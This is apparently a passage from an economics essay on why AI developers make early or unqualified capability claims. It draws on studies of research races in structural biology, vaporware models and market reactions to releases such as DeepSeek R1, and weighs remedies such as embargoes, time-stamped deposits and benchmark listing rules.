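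In this model, the rival's chance of getting there first affects only the payoff from waiting. Competition therefore pushes a developer to announce early but gives it no direct reason to drop the label. It might do so indirectly, because a cautious claim can look weak beside rivals' confident ones. If that reduced the share of value a labelled claim keeps from 80% to 70%, its payoff would be only 59, the lowest of the three choices even with the penalty for error at 300.

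Every claim in the model is also either right or wrong, but the scores for o3 and Llama 4 came from real tests and still misled readers about the versions the public would get. A developer may expect a smaller penalty for a misleading but accurate number than for a false one, which would make leaving out the qualification more tempting than it appears in the table.

### What racing does to quality

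Some of the best evidence that competition makes people cut corners comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures. The archive has objective scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could separate the quality of the work from the importance of the protein. Its dates also show when two teams were working on the same protein.

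Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, counting only the first deposit of each protein. They used facts that researchers could know in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. Structures ranked at the 90th percentile for predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the higher-ranked structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

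Adjusting for the size of the structure, to test whether promising proteins are simply harder to work out, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also studied structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. Unlike other scientists, they spent slightly longer on promising structures than on less promising ones, and the drop in quality was much smaller. If hidden difficulties affect both kinds of team equally, competition shortens work on a promising structure by more than four months and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

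Hill and Stein tested the same idea directly in a survey experiment. They told some structural biologists that a competing team was very likely and others that it was very unlikely. Those told a competitor was likely planned to finish in 11 months on average, and the others in 17. They scored only 3.4% lower on planned quality checks, though the drop was larger for the most substantial checks, such as repeating key experiments. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields gave broadly similar results. Most of the scientists contacted did not reply, and those who did may not act as they said they would.

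Later teams eventually made up about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with new experiments. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Hill and Stein expect similar effects in other fields if researchers agree on which problems matter, lose a lot when someone else finishes first, and need steady work to produce good research. Famous mathematical problems clearly meet the first condition. The hurried releases of September 2026 fit the pattern in one respect, because the theorems were correct but the rush left the papers hard to read. But Hill and Stein measured the quality of research, not the wording of announcements, so their study doesn't show that competition makes people drop qualifications.

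*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, an earlier paper by Hill and Stein (2023), suggests that the three-choice model undervalues second place. In structural biology, the paper found, a team that loses a race gets less attention but is only 2.6% less likely to publish. The model gives second place zero points, but if it were worth more than about 26, waiting would be the best choice. Second place may be worth less than that to an AI company that mainly wants headlines.

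### Products announced before they are ready

Economists have studied early product announcements, mostly in the computer industry, since long before the current AI companies existed. A product that a company announces but delivers late or never is called "vaporware". In the 1960s, IBM announced its System/360 computers far ahead of delivery, and the US Department of Justice later accused it of using the announcement to hurt competitors.

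An early announcement can matter most when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed that announcing such a product in advance can determine whether it replaces an older one, because some buyers will wait for it. This can leave people better or worse off overall. Even a truthful announcement can harm owners of the older product, because fewer new users will join them. OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it, which could have made some customers wait too, although people can often switch between AI models more easily than between computer systems.

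Bayus, Jain and Rao showed in a 2001 model that a company may deliberately announce a product it can't deliver on time to discourage competitors from developing their own. They also found that 47% of 123 major software products announced between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late. Software often runs late for ordinary reasons, so this is not the share of companies that were bluffing. In AI, a claim can also attract competition, as the false rumour before the Navier–Stokes proof did.

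Bayus and his colleagues assumed that lying harms a company. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) explains how that harm could arise. In its model, a company sells two products, one after the other. The company knows before customers do whether each product will be good, and it wants them to wait for its product instead of buying an existing one.

1. Before the second product, the company has no future sales to protect, so it would always promise high quality. Customers ignore the promise and judge the company by its record.
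2. Before the first product, a lie persuades more customers to wait. But they discover the truth when the product arrives, and fewer of them will wait for the second.
3. A company with strong research expects its second product to be good, so it has more to lose from a damaged reputation. The most capable companies therefore admit it when their first product will be poor, and the others lie.

Customers can't tell in advance which kind of company they are dealing with, but they can discount every promise accordingly. Choi and colleagues conclude that customers are better off with these announcements than without them, even though some are false. This result depends on customers eventually seeing the product, which may never happen if a developer makes a claim about an internal model and doesn't release it.

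### How investors respond to AI claims

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer affiliated with a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1. DeepSeek said the base model had cost $5.576 million to train, a figure that left out earlier research and trial runs. By comparison, an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 was about $79 million.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, fell 17% between 24 and 27 January. Investors apparently feared that developers would need far fewer chips. Taboga notes that most of the evidence for DeepSeek's low costs came from DeepSeek itself, and that later analyses cast doubt on it. R1 had come out on 20 January, but prices moved mainly after outsiders had published analyses and data on its use, so investors were not reacting only to the company's announcement.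 The fall also came during an earnings season, so Taboga does not attribute all of it to DeepSeek. Demand for AI chips did not decline over the next 18 months, which suggests that investors drew the wrong conclusion whether or not DeepSeek's figures were accurate.

When another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it made no comparable claim about costs. This time the largest losses in Taboga's comparison were among rival Chinese developers. Zhipu AI's shares fell 35.1% in two days, though other news also affected markets that week. A convincing launch can evidently hurt competitors, which gives them a reason to respond quickly with claims of their own.

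Broader studies also find that investors pay attention. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Around the release dates, shares with the most exposure to AI outperformed shares with the least. An exploratory study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), found that share prices reacted unevenly to news about AI agents in early 2026, falling most at companies whose revenue the technology most threatened.

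These studies suggest that an AI announcement can be very valuable, but they don't compare qualified claims with unqualified ones or measure how much a correction harms the developer. The 200-point penalty in the three-choice model is therefore still a guess.

### The case for announcing early

Even without new rules, false claims may hurt the companies that make them. Fisher and colleagues argued in 1983, in defence of IBM, that a company that breaks its promises quickly loses credibility and sales. There is some evidence for this. Hendricks and Singhal found in 1997 that companies' market value fell by 5.25% on average when they announced that a product would miss its deadline. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that share prices rise after early announcements that contain evidence but don't react to bluffs.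 OpenAI's greater care with its unit distance proof in May 2026, after the embarrassment over the Erdős problems, also fits the argument.

Reputation works less well when outsiders can't easily judge the product. They can tell when a developer misses a deadline, but they can't easily check a benchmark score if the test setup is undisclosed. Investors can misjudge even familiar products. Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017) reports that investors' reactions to the announcements of 208 new vehicles correctly predicted performance 48% to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

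Rivals can supply some of the expertise that ordinary investors lack, and they have a strong motive to find mistakes. Researchers at Cohere, which competes with Meta, helped expose Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which strengthened both results. But rivals can check only what they have access to, and they have reasons to be unfair. Competition is therefore most useful for checking published proofs and public models, where anyone can also check the rival's criticism.

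Early disclosure also lets others build on a result, as they soon did with OpenAI's unit distance proof and its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A warning about dangerous capabilities may be useful even before anyone has confirmed it, because software maintainers need time to prepare.

Hill and Stein found that structural genomics groups deposited their structures about seven months after collecting the data, on average, while other scientists took about 20 months. The groups saved much of that time by not writing papers. Their structures were also of slightly higher average quality, partly because they tended to be simpler. Researchers who are not competing for credit can therefore disclose quickly and still work carefully.

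A developer that says nothing about its internal models has no claims to correct, but its silence can still harm others. Scientists who don't know about a rival's failed approaches may waste time repeating them. In Hill and Stein's model, teams also compete harder because nobody can see who is ahead. Before the Navier–Stokes announcement, for example, a public statement of what Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had proved would have corrected the rumour that led OpenAI to start work. But the two had good reason to stay quiet, because an early statement could have shown competitors where to look.

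Companies may also stay silent for commercial reasons. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established company that does best by keeping its plans secret, because it can predict its market well and would gain little from telling customers about a new product. Such a company doesn't consider the public's interest in knowing what AI systems can do. That interest is the best argument against requiring full verification before any announcement, but it is not a good argument against labels, because a labelled claim reaches the public just as quickly.

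### Remedies that change the payoffs

A joint embargo reduces the chance that a rival announces while a developer waits. In the three-choice model, waiting becomes the best choice once that chance falls below about 22%. But a developer outside the agreement can still announce first, as OpenAI did at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. An embargo is more likely to hold if it covers every serious competitor, sets one date in writing, and makes a company that breaks it lose something, such as its official grade.

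Structural biologists once had an informal norm for early announcements. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, an early and uncertain step, others usually left that team to work out the structure. Hill and Stein report that this norm became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. Mathematicians could try a similar norm for the period between finding a proof and writing it up. Under such a norm, OpenAI might have held back when Buckmaster wrote to it about his forthcoming work. The norm would need limits, since a company with thousands of AI agents could otherwise reserve hundreds of problems at once.

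Time-stamped deposits don't require rivals to cooperate. A developer could deposit an encrypted proof, or publish a hash as Anthropic did for its software flaws, and reveal the contents later. Suppose half of the 100 points come from priority and half from publicity. If a rival announces first, a developer with a deposit loses only the publicity. Waiting then scores 0.9 × (100 − 0.3 × 50), or 76.5, which is higher than the other two choices.

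This works only if other researchers accept the deposit as proof of priority. Deposits also need a deadline for release. Hill and Stein note in an appendix to *Scooped!* that scientists prefer to delay releasing deposited structures as long as possible to keep a competitive advantage, which led to a policy change in 1998. A deposit is also of little use for a benchmark score, because it can't show whether the developer ran the test fairly.

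Journals can make it more worthwhile to publish second. In 2017 the biology journal eLife said it would not penalise a paper because a similar one had appeared a few weeks or months earlier. Other journals have made similar commitments. Organisations that publicise AI results could do the same by publicising a careful second announcement as prominently as a hurried first one, though news organisations have less reason to do so.

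A benchmark's owner can make announcing early less valuable by listing only scores from tests it ran itself. In the model, waiting becomes the best choice if this rule cuts the value of an unchecked claim by just 8%. The tests need not cost much to run. Taboga reports that running the full set in one independent index, from the research company Artificial Analysis, cost between about $640 and $5,630 for each of six leading AI models in 2026. Access is a greater obstacle, because the owner needs the AI model before launch day to publish scores at the same time as the developer.

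A listing rule also doesn't affect what a developer writes in its own launch post, as OpenAI's choice of ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-6 Astra showed. Benchmark owners could address this by offering early testing only to developers that agree to name the harness wherever they quote the score.
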